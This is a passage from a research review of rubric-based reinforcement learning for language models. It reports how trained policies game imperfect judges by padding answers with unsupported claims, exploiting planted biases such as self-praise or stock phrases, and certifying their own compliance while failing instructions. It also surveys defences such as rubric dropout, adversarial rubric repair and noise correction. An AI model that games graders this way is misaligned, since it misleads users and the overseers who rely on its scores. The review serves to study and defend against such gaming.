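| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoidance of a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

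The policy improved most on disclaimers and topic mentions, which are easy to add without knowing more about the subject. It got worse at avoiding named faults.

The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer might be misleading, irrelevant or subtly false. Expert-written rubrics have the same imbalance, but to a lesser degree. In HealthBench, presence-based criteria have 76.1% of the weight.

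During training, as answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, they also got longer (correlation 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the policy added errors mainly by making more claims, rather than by becoming less accurate per claim. A reward for the share of supported claims would do little to discourage this, because a long answer with ten errors can have the same share of supported claims as a short answer with two.

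### Testing the explanation

Correlations can't show that the balance of criteria caused the decline, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per configuration. Two later papers repeated the finding and tested possible causes.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on RubricHub questions with a different judge. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, it rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's on only 3.1% of medical questions and 38.6% of science questions. Mahmoud and colleagues got almost the same science figure, 37.6%, with the strong judge.

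Ryu and colleagues describe the usual rubric reward as recall without precision. It measures how much of the desired content an answer contains, but not how much of the answer is necessary and true. In medicine, training raised the weighted share of criteria met from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and answers became almost four times as long.

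Ryu and colleagues increased the weight of absence-based criteria, but the trained model was still preferred on only 8.5% of medical questions, and its answers were about as long as before. The rubrics' main weakness may be that these criteria cover too few faults. Giving more weight to a criterion against one false claim does not penalize the many others that a longer answer might contain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on the weighted sum, which had lowered the score on the physicians' consensus criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Several other changes left the problem in place or pointed away from other causes:

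- Making the answers 42% shorter gave a score of 27.1, so length alone isn't to blame.
- Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight of duplicates and formatting gave 25.3.
- Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers from RubricHub, with no reward, raised the score to 66.3, so the rubric data did no harm when used in this way.

Combining the marks differently did help. The two explanations are compatible. A weighted sum rewards each addition separately, and a rubric with mostly presence-based criteria deducts little for useless or wrong additions.

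The effect also depends on the task. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score for how well answers suited the user by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

### How far to trust judgement without a rubric

The claim that trained models got worse overall is based on the preferences of language models that judged without a rubric, and these preferences can change with the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to rate conciseness separately and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's short answers.

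Ryu and colleagues found that a judge's preferences can depend heavily on its prompt. They trained one policy with a modified reward, and its medical answers were still nearly three times as long as the original model's. The judge preferred this policy on 20.7% of questions when given Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, and on 88.6% when given a prompt from another project. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the standard rubric reward fared with the other project's prompt.

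Judges given the same prompt can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared science answers from before and after training, without a rubric. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1.2%. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model's answers, GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7%.

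Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask experts to compare the answers as a whole, so the evidence that answers became longer and contained more false claims is stronger than the evidence that readers would like them less.

### Why fact-checking and synthesis are exposed

The imbalance between presence and absence matters especially for fact-checking and synthesis because their quality depends heavily on avoiding false claims. A fact-check may include nine correct pieces of background and still reach the wrong verdict because of one false premise. In a literature synthesis, an invented finding can mislead readers even if the other forty citations are sound.

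There is nearly always another relevant study or caveat to add to a synthesis, so a reward for inclusion gives the policy no reason to stop. In DR Tulu's training, more than half of the search-based criteria stated a fact that the report should contain. Such criteria help catch omissions, but they don't penalise a report for giving a weak study too much space. They also suit claims with clear answers better than claims for which the right verdict is "not enough information".

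Criteria that require something to be absent are also harder to mark. A judge can check whether a report mentions a trial by reading the report. To mark "contains no false statements", it has to check every statement against outside evidence, which few rubric judges can do during training.

Some of what the panel penalised in medical answers would be less of a problem in a literature review, whose readers usually want broader coverage than patients do. The conciseness results therefore may not apply directly to research reports, but the additional false claims would still be a problem there.

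### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which of them a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CHERRL, a test environment that plants one known bias at a time. One judge scores the output against the rubric, and another looks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

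$$R = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \cdot [\text{feature present}]$$

Because the program records both parts, it can show when the policy starts earning reward from the feature instead of from better work.

The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. They dated its start to the first step at which both the extra reward and the feature's frequency among top-scoring outputs passed set thresholds:

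| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words, such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

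The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and is above 1 if good answers had the feature more often than poor ones. Within each dataset, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these features along with the good answers that contain them, while features found mostly in poor answers get little reinforcement.

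GRPO also can't reward a feature that appears in none of the rollouts for a prompt. This may be why the policy never exploited warm closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, since both were rare there.

Six runs with one small policy are not enough to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds, though, policies that write research reports would first exploit features that normally accompany careful work, such as citations, precise figures and statements of uncertainty. This kind of gaming would also be among the hardest to notice.

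Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In the "feel free" run, the phrase went from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 steps. But the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, apparently because it was hard for the policy to produce. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Doubling the bonus made hacking start sooner but didn't make the format spread faster.

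The self-praise bias, which the policy found last, did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 31.7 to 33.3. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the same starting scores to 36.1 and 23.7. The harm did not show on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, where the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, slightly above the 8.5 of the policy trained without the bias.

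A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is probably larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so real hacking may develop more slowly. But self-praise also appears when nobody plants a bias. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a policy trained with a rubric reward. On an instruction-following test, the policy ended 133 of 541 answers with remarks certifying its own work, and 56 of those explicitly claimed that the answer complied with the instructions. The same policy failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. Its accuracy rose by 12 points when the test also accepted answers that passed without their first or last line or their bold and italic formatting, so the material the policy had added around its answers was breaking the instructions.

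## Methods for detecting and limiting gaming

The exploitation rate shows when a judge has begun to give undeserved credit, but computing it requires running three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. Other researchers try to prevent gaming by changing the rubric before or during training.

### Knowing when to stop

The warning sign is the "self-internalization gap". At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test questions with the rubric in view. A program then compares how probable each answer is under the policy with and without the rubric:

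$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \ell_{\text{without}}(o_i) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o_i) \right]$$

Here o_i is one of the N = 3,000 answers, and ℓ is the average log-probability of its tokens. If ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the answer contributes −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, Δ rises towards 0.

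The rubric-guided answers make a good target because they are much better than anything the policy writes without the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy a score of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score the policy reached without the rubric when trained with the weak judge. The quality of the rubric-guided answers also held steady during both weak-judge runs, so Δ didn't rise merely because the target got worse.

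In each of the four main runs, Δ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Δ always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, so a developer could stop training at Δ's peak without running a panel.

Stopping on time improved the panel reward only slightly. In the weak-judge medical runs with policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45–1.81% below the best panel reward, while the checkpoint chosen by Δ scored at most 0.13% below it. Stopping early also saves computing time.

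The gap, Δ, doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out, because the rubric defines the target. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, but the panel usually preferred the original model's medical answers when judging without the rubric.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A shortcut earns the most reward when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary may get credit for being "well organised" on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes such shortcuts less reliable.

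The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. All rollouts for a prompt share the same reduced rubric, since GRPO would otherwise compare scores on different scales. The program draws a new selection of at least three criteria at each step. The method needs no extra judge calls.

On average, hiding criteria shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely removes. What changes is how reliable the lead is. If the program hides each criterion independently with probability f, the variance of the lead is

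$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is the answer's mark on it minus the group's average mark. Suppose that one answer leads by 1.0 on a single criterion, while another leads by 0.2 on each of five. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and only 0.22 for the broadly better one. The single-criterion lead disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

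They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. The medical test was the hard part of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, whose questions come from academic surveys. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores are the stronger judge's, and the gap is how much higher the training judge's scores were:

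| Test | Criteria hidden | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Average gap, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| HealthBench | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| HealthBench | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

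Dropout narrowed the gap by about 2 points in medicine and nearly 8 in science. It hardly changed the best score, so its main effect was to slow the later decline. On ResearchQA, even the run with half the criteria hidden fell 16 points from its peak by step 600. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 10 points higher than the later average with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have helped more, and dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

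The gains are also less certain than they appear in the table, because nearly every figure comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated the 50% setting only for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. Its later average was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

Hiding too many criteria lowers performance. With 60% hidden, the medical average was 27.7, slightly below the result without dropout. A simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most, lowered the average to 27.0. Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting increases the optimization pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

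Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can still reward a shortcut while another is hidden. A rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, has three criteria that require the answer to say that the injury becomes rare in older children. Independent dropout at 50% hides all three only one time in eight. "Block dropout" groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so all three are hidden about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across the two tests and three model sizes. But the grouping is imperfect, and in the same rubric it separated two criteria about the peak age of 2 to 3 years.

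### Attacking the rubric before training

Hiding criteria can't supply one that the rubric lacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing and vague criteria before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the question alone, and then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
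2. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. Another model checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has preserved the other valid criteria.

The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, the answer to a question about the capital of France is that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so this answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

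The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The pairs covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, chat and safety. The table shows how often each kind of rubric gave the better answer the higher score, with ties counting as half:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after the attacker only described possible defects | 71.7% |
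| Revised after the attacker wrote answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little, while writing a bad answer that passed the rubric produced a larger gain. RubricArmor mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

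The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 chat requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Chasing the Tail* had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor had a higher length-corrected win rate (33.6% against 31.9%). These results are indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers did not track the gap between the training judge and a stronger one.

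Seven rounds of attack are far fewer than the attempts a policy makes in training. A criterion that checks whether a response places Paris in Europe would not catch an invented population figure. For philosophical arguments, checking whether a defect is real would be difficult for the same reason it is for RLAC's critic, which is that there is no outside validator.

### Writing criteria from strong answers

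Two methods from 2025 get new criteria by comparing answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* updates the rubric during training, as DR Tulu's evolving rubrics do. As Mahmoud and colleagues summarise the argument, a rubric written in advance can miss failures that emerge only as the policy changes. *Chasing the Tail* focuses on errors at the top of the reward scale, where very good answers are hardest to distinguish from those that merely score well.

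That part of the scale matters more as training goes on. Once all 16 answers to the migraine question meet all four criteria, their scores can differ only because of the judge's mistakes. Comparing two of these answers might show that only one explains why people who take the supplement could differ from people who don't, and a new criterion could reward that explanation.

*Rubric Armor* criticises such methods for relying on whatever answers are available, which may not include any that exploit the rubric's weaknesses. This objection is weaker when the answers come from the policy during training, because once the policy has found a shortcut, it will appear in those answers. But the model that compares the answers still has to identify it as a shortcut rather than a strength.

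### Random errors and errors a policy can seek out

Some errors need no such defence, because averaging removes them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, consider a grader that accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate ρ₀ and rejects right ones at a fixed rate ρ₁. If both rates are known, and together they are less than 1, a program can replace the observed reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

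$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The grader accepts 80% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Individual rewards are still often wrong, but over many rollouts they average out to the correct values.

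Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction when it standardises the rewards within each group. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In mathematics training with artificial errors at these rates, this method performed nearly as well as training without errors.

The calculation fails if the policy can influence the error rate. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 90% of wrong answers that open with a certain phrase. If 5% of wrong answers have the phrase, the overall rate of false acceptance is 14%. Using that rate in the formula gives:

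| Answer | Chance of acceptance | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 1.00 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 10% | −0.06 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 90% | 1.15 |

A wrong answer with the phrase now earns more than a right one, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every wrong answer has it, ρ₀ is 0.9, the two rates add up to more than 1, and the formula no longer works. Measuring the rates again can't fix this, because by then the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

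Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model judges accepted 35–67% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step". They show that a bias remains whenever the grader's errors correlate with features that the policy can make more or less likely, and they recommend a more robust grader for such cases.

Another test used errors that depended on an answer's format. The correction still raised the average mathematics score to about 31–32%, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 17.6% for training without a correction. But only the false rejection rate varied with format. The false acceptance rate was always 20%, so the policy could not raise its reward by changing the format of wrong answers.

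### How good a judge has to be

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training with rubrics tolerates wrong rewards. Three of them had previously added random errors to the results of programming tests and found that error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by only about 1 point. In the new paper, they used the mistakes that real judges make instead of adding errors.

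They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench, another test with expert-written rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges, and 12 other models as training judges. The table gives some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on hard HealthBench questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which would be 1 if a training judge always matched the reference judges:

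| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.16 |

Gemma 4 26B did as well as any judge in the table, and grading 1,000 answers with it costs about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference judge. No policy was trained with a reference judge, so the experiment can't show whether the more expensive grading would have produced a better policy.

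Some cheap judges were also bad choices. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but the policy trained with it fell to half its starting score, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. When LFM2 24B was the judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token.

These findings conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the title suggests. Both teams studied the errors of real judges, which a policy can exploit, and both found that an imperfect judge can still produce real improvement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak-judge policy finished above its starting score on HealthBench. A cheaper judge also isn't necessarily weaker, since Gemma 4 26B led to a higher score here than the more expensive gpt-oss-120B, which was Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge.

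The studies differ mainly in what they measured. Plesner and colleagues compared policies after a fixed number of training steps, 99 on HealthBench and 49 on PRBench, and did not test specifically for reward hacking. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and in *Rubric Dropout*, HealthBench scores began to fall only after 200 steps or more. Step counts are only roughly comparable, however, because the shorter HealthBench runs had already gone through their training questions about three times.

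Even the short runs showed possible signs of gaming. On PRBench, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The reference judges also graded with rubrics, so they would not have penalised faults that the rubrics omit. The results therefore support trying inexpensive judges, but not training against one for longer without checking the policy by other means.

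### What each defence covers

Most of these defences address either judge errors or omissions in the rubric, but not both:

| Defence | Judge errors | Omissions in the rubric | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Reduces them | No | Medical and science questions |
| Self-internalization gap | Shows when to stop | No | Medical and science questions |
| Rubric Dropout | Slows their exploitation | No | Medical questions, ResearchQA |
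| RubricArmor | Only those due to vague criteria | Yes | General chat |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Only those due to vague criteria | Yes | General chat, in *Rubric Armor* |
| Evolving rubrics | Not directly | Yes | Research reports |
| Length caps | No | Limit padding only | Research plans |
| Correction for known error rates | Random errors only | No | Mathematics |

None of these tests involved fact-checking verdicts or philosophical arguments. ResearchQA is the closest to literature synthesis, apart from DR Tulu's research reports. With half the ResearchQA criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 600 met 55.9% of the comparison criteria, compared with 41.9% when none were hidden, and 64.8% of the criteria about limitations, compared with 52.4%. It met only 0.5% of the criteria requiring citations, whether or not criteria were hidden.

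## Supply, cost and transfer of expert-graded tasks

Rubric-based training needs many questions and rubrics, however good the judge is. DR Tulu was trained on about 9,000 research questions, and Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 questions in each of two fields. Four public collections produced their rubrics in three ways. People wrote the rubrics in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) and *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) drew on survey articles, which review the research on a topic, for its rubrics. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write its rubrics.

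| Collection | Source of the rubrics | Questions | Average criteria per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Lawyers and finance professionals | 1,100 | 18 |
| ResearchRubrics | People with science or engineering backgrounds | 101 | 26 |
| ResearchQA | Survey articles, through a small model | 21,400 | 7.5 |
| RubricHub | Several large models | about 110,000 | over 30 in medicine and writing |

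### Rubrics from experts

PRBench's 182 contributors based the questions on their own work. A second expert reviewed and edited each contribution. In a final check, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, though this check can detect only bad criteria, not missing ones. Experts agreed less on whether answers met the criteria. Two experts who marked the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about equally well (0.61).

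Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of work on ResearchRubrics, which is nearly 28 hours per question, or just over an hour per criterion. One person drafted the question and rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third did the final review. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, but they chose topics they knew rather than being specialists in each subject.

At that rate, rubrics for DR Tulu's 9,000 questions would take about 250,000 hours, or 125 people working full-time for a year. They would cost about $6 million at $25 an hour, the rate Yifei and colleagues paid annotators with doctoral-level training, and lawyers and doctors charge far more. A large AI company could afford this, but few university groups could. Rubrics used for training might need less review than those used in a benchmark, which would lower the cost.

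Applying a rubric is cheap by comparison. In a training run described in *Autorubric* (2026), a commercial judge model used expert-curated criteria to grade about 12,800 rollouts for roughly $12, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Having a model elaborate on experts' criteria seems a poor way to save the experts' time. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase the criteria, the judges' agreement with human markers fell from F1 scores of 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Adding short examples raised agreement by 0.01–0.03. Part of the drop may have occurred because rephrasing changed what some criteria meant, so a judge could apply the new version correctly and still disagree with people who had used the original.

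### Rubrics from published surveys

Survey articles are an existing source of expert judgement. Yifei and colleagues collected about 54,000 of them from leading journals and conferences, and used GPT-4.1-mini to turn sections into questions with reference answers. The model then wrote two sets of criteria for each question, one based on the question and reference answer, the other on the question alone. The final rubric keeps up to eight of the most important criteria, about 61% of which come from the first set. The training set has 16,900 questions.

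Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, checked a sample. They considered 96% of the questions at least slightly likely to reflect what researchers want to know, and thought 87% of the criteria deserved a sentence or more in the answer. Of the criteria written from the question alone, 11% were empty, unclear or wrong, and some required papers that don't exist. The quality in the other fields is less certain, because the annotators covered only 8 of the 75 fields and almost half of them worked on natural language processing.

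The rubrics helped a model judge a little in choosing the better of two answers. The judge agreed with the experts 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% with one, while experts agreed with each other 84% of the time.

ResearchQA is a good source of synthesis tasks but has few disputed questions, because a filter removes any question whose acceptable answers are likely to vary too much. The filter makes grading more reliable but excludes most of philosophy. Only 362 of the 21,400 questions come from the humanities and 55 from economics.

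### Rubrics from models

Li and colleagues built RubricHub in three steps:

1. A model writes criteria from the question, a sample response and general principles for good rubrics.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this separately, and a model merges their lists.
3. A model compares two of the best responses and adds criteria that separate an exceptional response from an excellent one.

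A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench after training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without these steps, and 66.2 after training on rubrics from the full process. Li and colleagues also kept Gunjal and colleagues' questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

Their best medical policy scored 69.3, above the 67.2 they list for GPT-5. This score is probably a better measure of how well the policy satisfies rubrics than of its medical ability. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a different policy on RubricHub and found that it met more criteria, but its answers became much longer and less accurate overall.

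In the human check on RubricHub, people and models marked the same 940 criteria, and a judge with 30 billion parameters agreed well with the people (F1 score of 0.90). This shows that a judge can apply the criteria, but not that the criteria are correct or complete.

Li and colleagues also left out penalties for mistakes, because including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. The decision makes sense for the benchmark, but it removes one of the few parts of a rubric that discourage false claims.

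Model-written rubrics can also reward overconfidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubric writers on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. In one case, the evidence included no trials on preventing an infection and gave no probability of prevention. An unsupported inference still scored higher on the rubric than an answer that kept to the evidence.

A possible compromise is to use human judgements to train the rubric writer, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does. Its sample rubric for a report on common network failures lists typical symptoms, a clear structure and a professional tone as criteria. These are sensible, but they would suit a report on almost any technical fault.

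### What a small expert set can do

The same amount of expert time supports much more training if experts use it to train or test a judge instead of grading rollouts directly. According to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, rating a short position and critique for LMCA takes about 5–15 minutes on average, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* mentions ratings that took more than 30 minutes. At an assumed 10–30 minutes each, LMCA's 2,140 ratings would have taken roughly 360 to 1,070 hours, excluding time spent writing critiques and discussing disagreements. If experts had to rate every rollout, that many ratings would cover about four steps of the DeepSeek run with 512 graded outputs per step.

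A judge trained on expert ratings can grade any number of outputs. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a judge halved its ranking error after training on 262 critiques, which would take about 45 to 130 hours to rate at 10 to 30 minutes each.

The choice of examples matters when so few are expert-graded. For LMCA, judge models scored a large number of model-written critiques, and the researchers picked many of those on which the best judges disagreed. This directs expert time to cases that models find hard. But in the 2025 version, few positions had both good and bad critiques, and long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising the researchers' style.

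Small sets can also be used to test for large differences. The expert comparison of research plans took 225 hours for 100 goals. A preference rate based on 100 independent comparisons has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to detect that a policy has become much worse, but not to choose between two rubrics whose results differ by a point or two.

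A few hundred questions are probably too few to train a policy for long. *Autorubric* used about 320 in its training run. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. One run can't show that repetition caused the decline. For larger collections, models have to write most of the material while experts check a sample.

### Transfer to other tests

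If rubric training improved reasoning in general, a modest supply of rubrics might be enough, because not every subject would need its own. The most direct test is *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), which used technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information to generate about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5–10 criteria. A model with 120 billion parameters wrote the rubrics once, and a cheaper one with 20 billion did the repeated grading.

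The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, answered without seeing the source passage, while the judge had the passage and the rubric. On new questions from the same collection, the policy's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A model trained to imitate answers scored 41.8%. The same judge graded the training and test answers, so some of the policy's gain could be reward hacking.

The other tests have answer keys, which rules out that explanation:

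| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Bhattarai and colleagues attribute the larger gains on GPQA to its similarity to the training questions. But GPQA questions have four answer options, and the original model scored no better than chance. Training may have improved the model's grasp of science, or only its handling of the multiple-choice format. The Diamond questions are a subset of the main set, so the gains on the two sets are not independent.

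The paper also doesn't compare the imitation-trained model on these tests, so the benefit might come from practice on scientific questions rather than from the rubrics. All the results come from a single training run.

RubricHub provides further evidence of transfer to science. Reinforcement learning on its science rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 38.8% to 58.4%. The version post-trained by Qwen3's developer scored 51.1% without extended reasoning. This version is a more informative baseline, because the base model has not been trained to answer questions helpfully, which makes the gain over it look larger.

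Rubrics can also supplement answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which training on a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards beat training on either alone. All of this evidence concerns questions with known answers, so it doesn't establish that rubric training helps a model weigh conflicting studies or judge a philosophical objection.

### What laboratories disclose

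Several AI companies use model-judged rewards for tasks without answer keys, but they describe the method in much less detail than academic papers do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per answer. Voting raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

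For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces DeepSeek's conventional reward model with rubric-guided training data and a "generative reward model", which reasons about an output before scoring it. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this approach makes scoring robust and needed only a "minimal set" of human annotations.

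DeepSeek doesn't say how many rubrics or annotations it used for this reward model, who wrote them, or which tasks they covered. It also doesn't compare the model with an outside judge. That comparison matters because in Zhou's experiment, a self-judging model's wrong answers became more convincing but no fewer. DeepSeek's model is far larger and had some human annotations, so it may avoid this problem, but the description doesn't show whether it does.

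*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as models whose developers used rubric-like criteria. GLM-5's criteria were for chat and role-playing and included creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. According to the survey, companies often document such practices only partially. All four models come from Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters, so these disclosures are weak evidence of practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

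### The case for supplying the data

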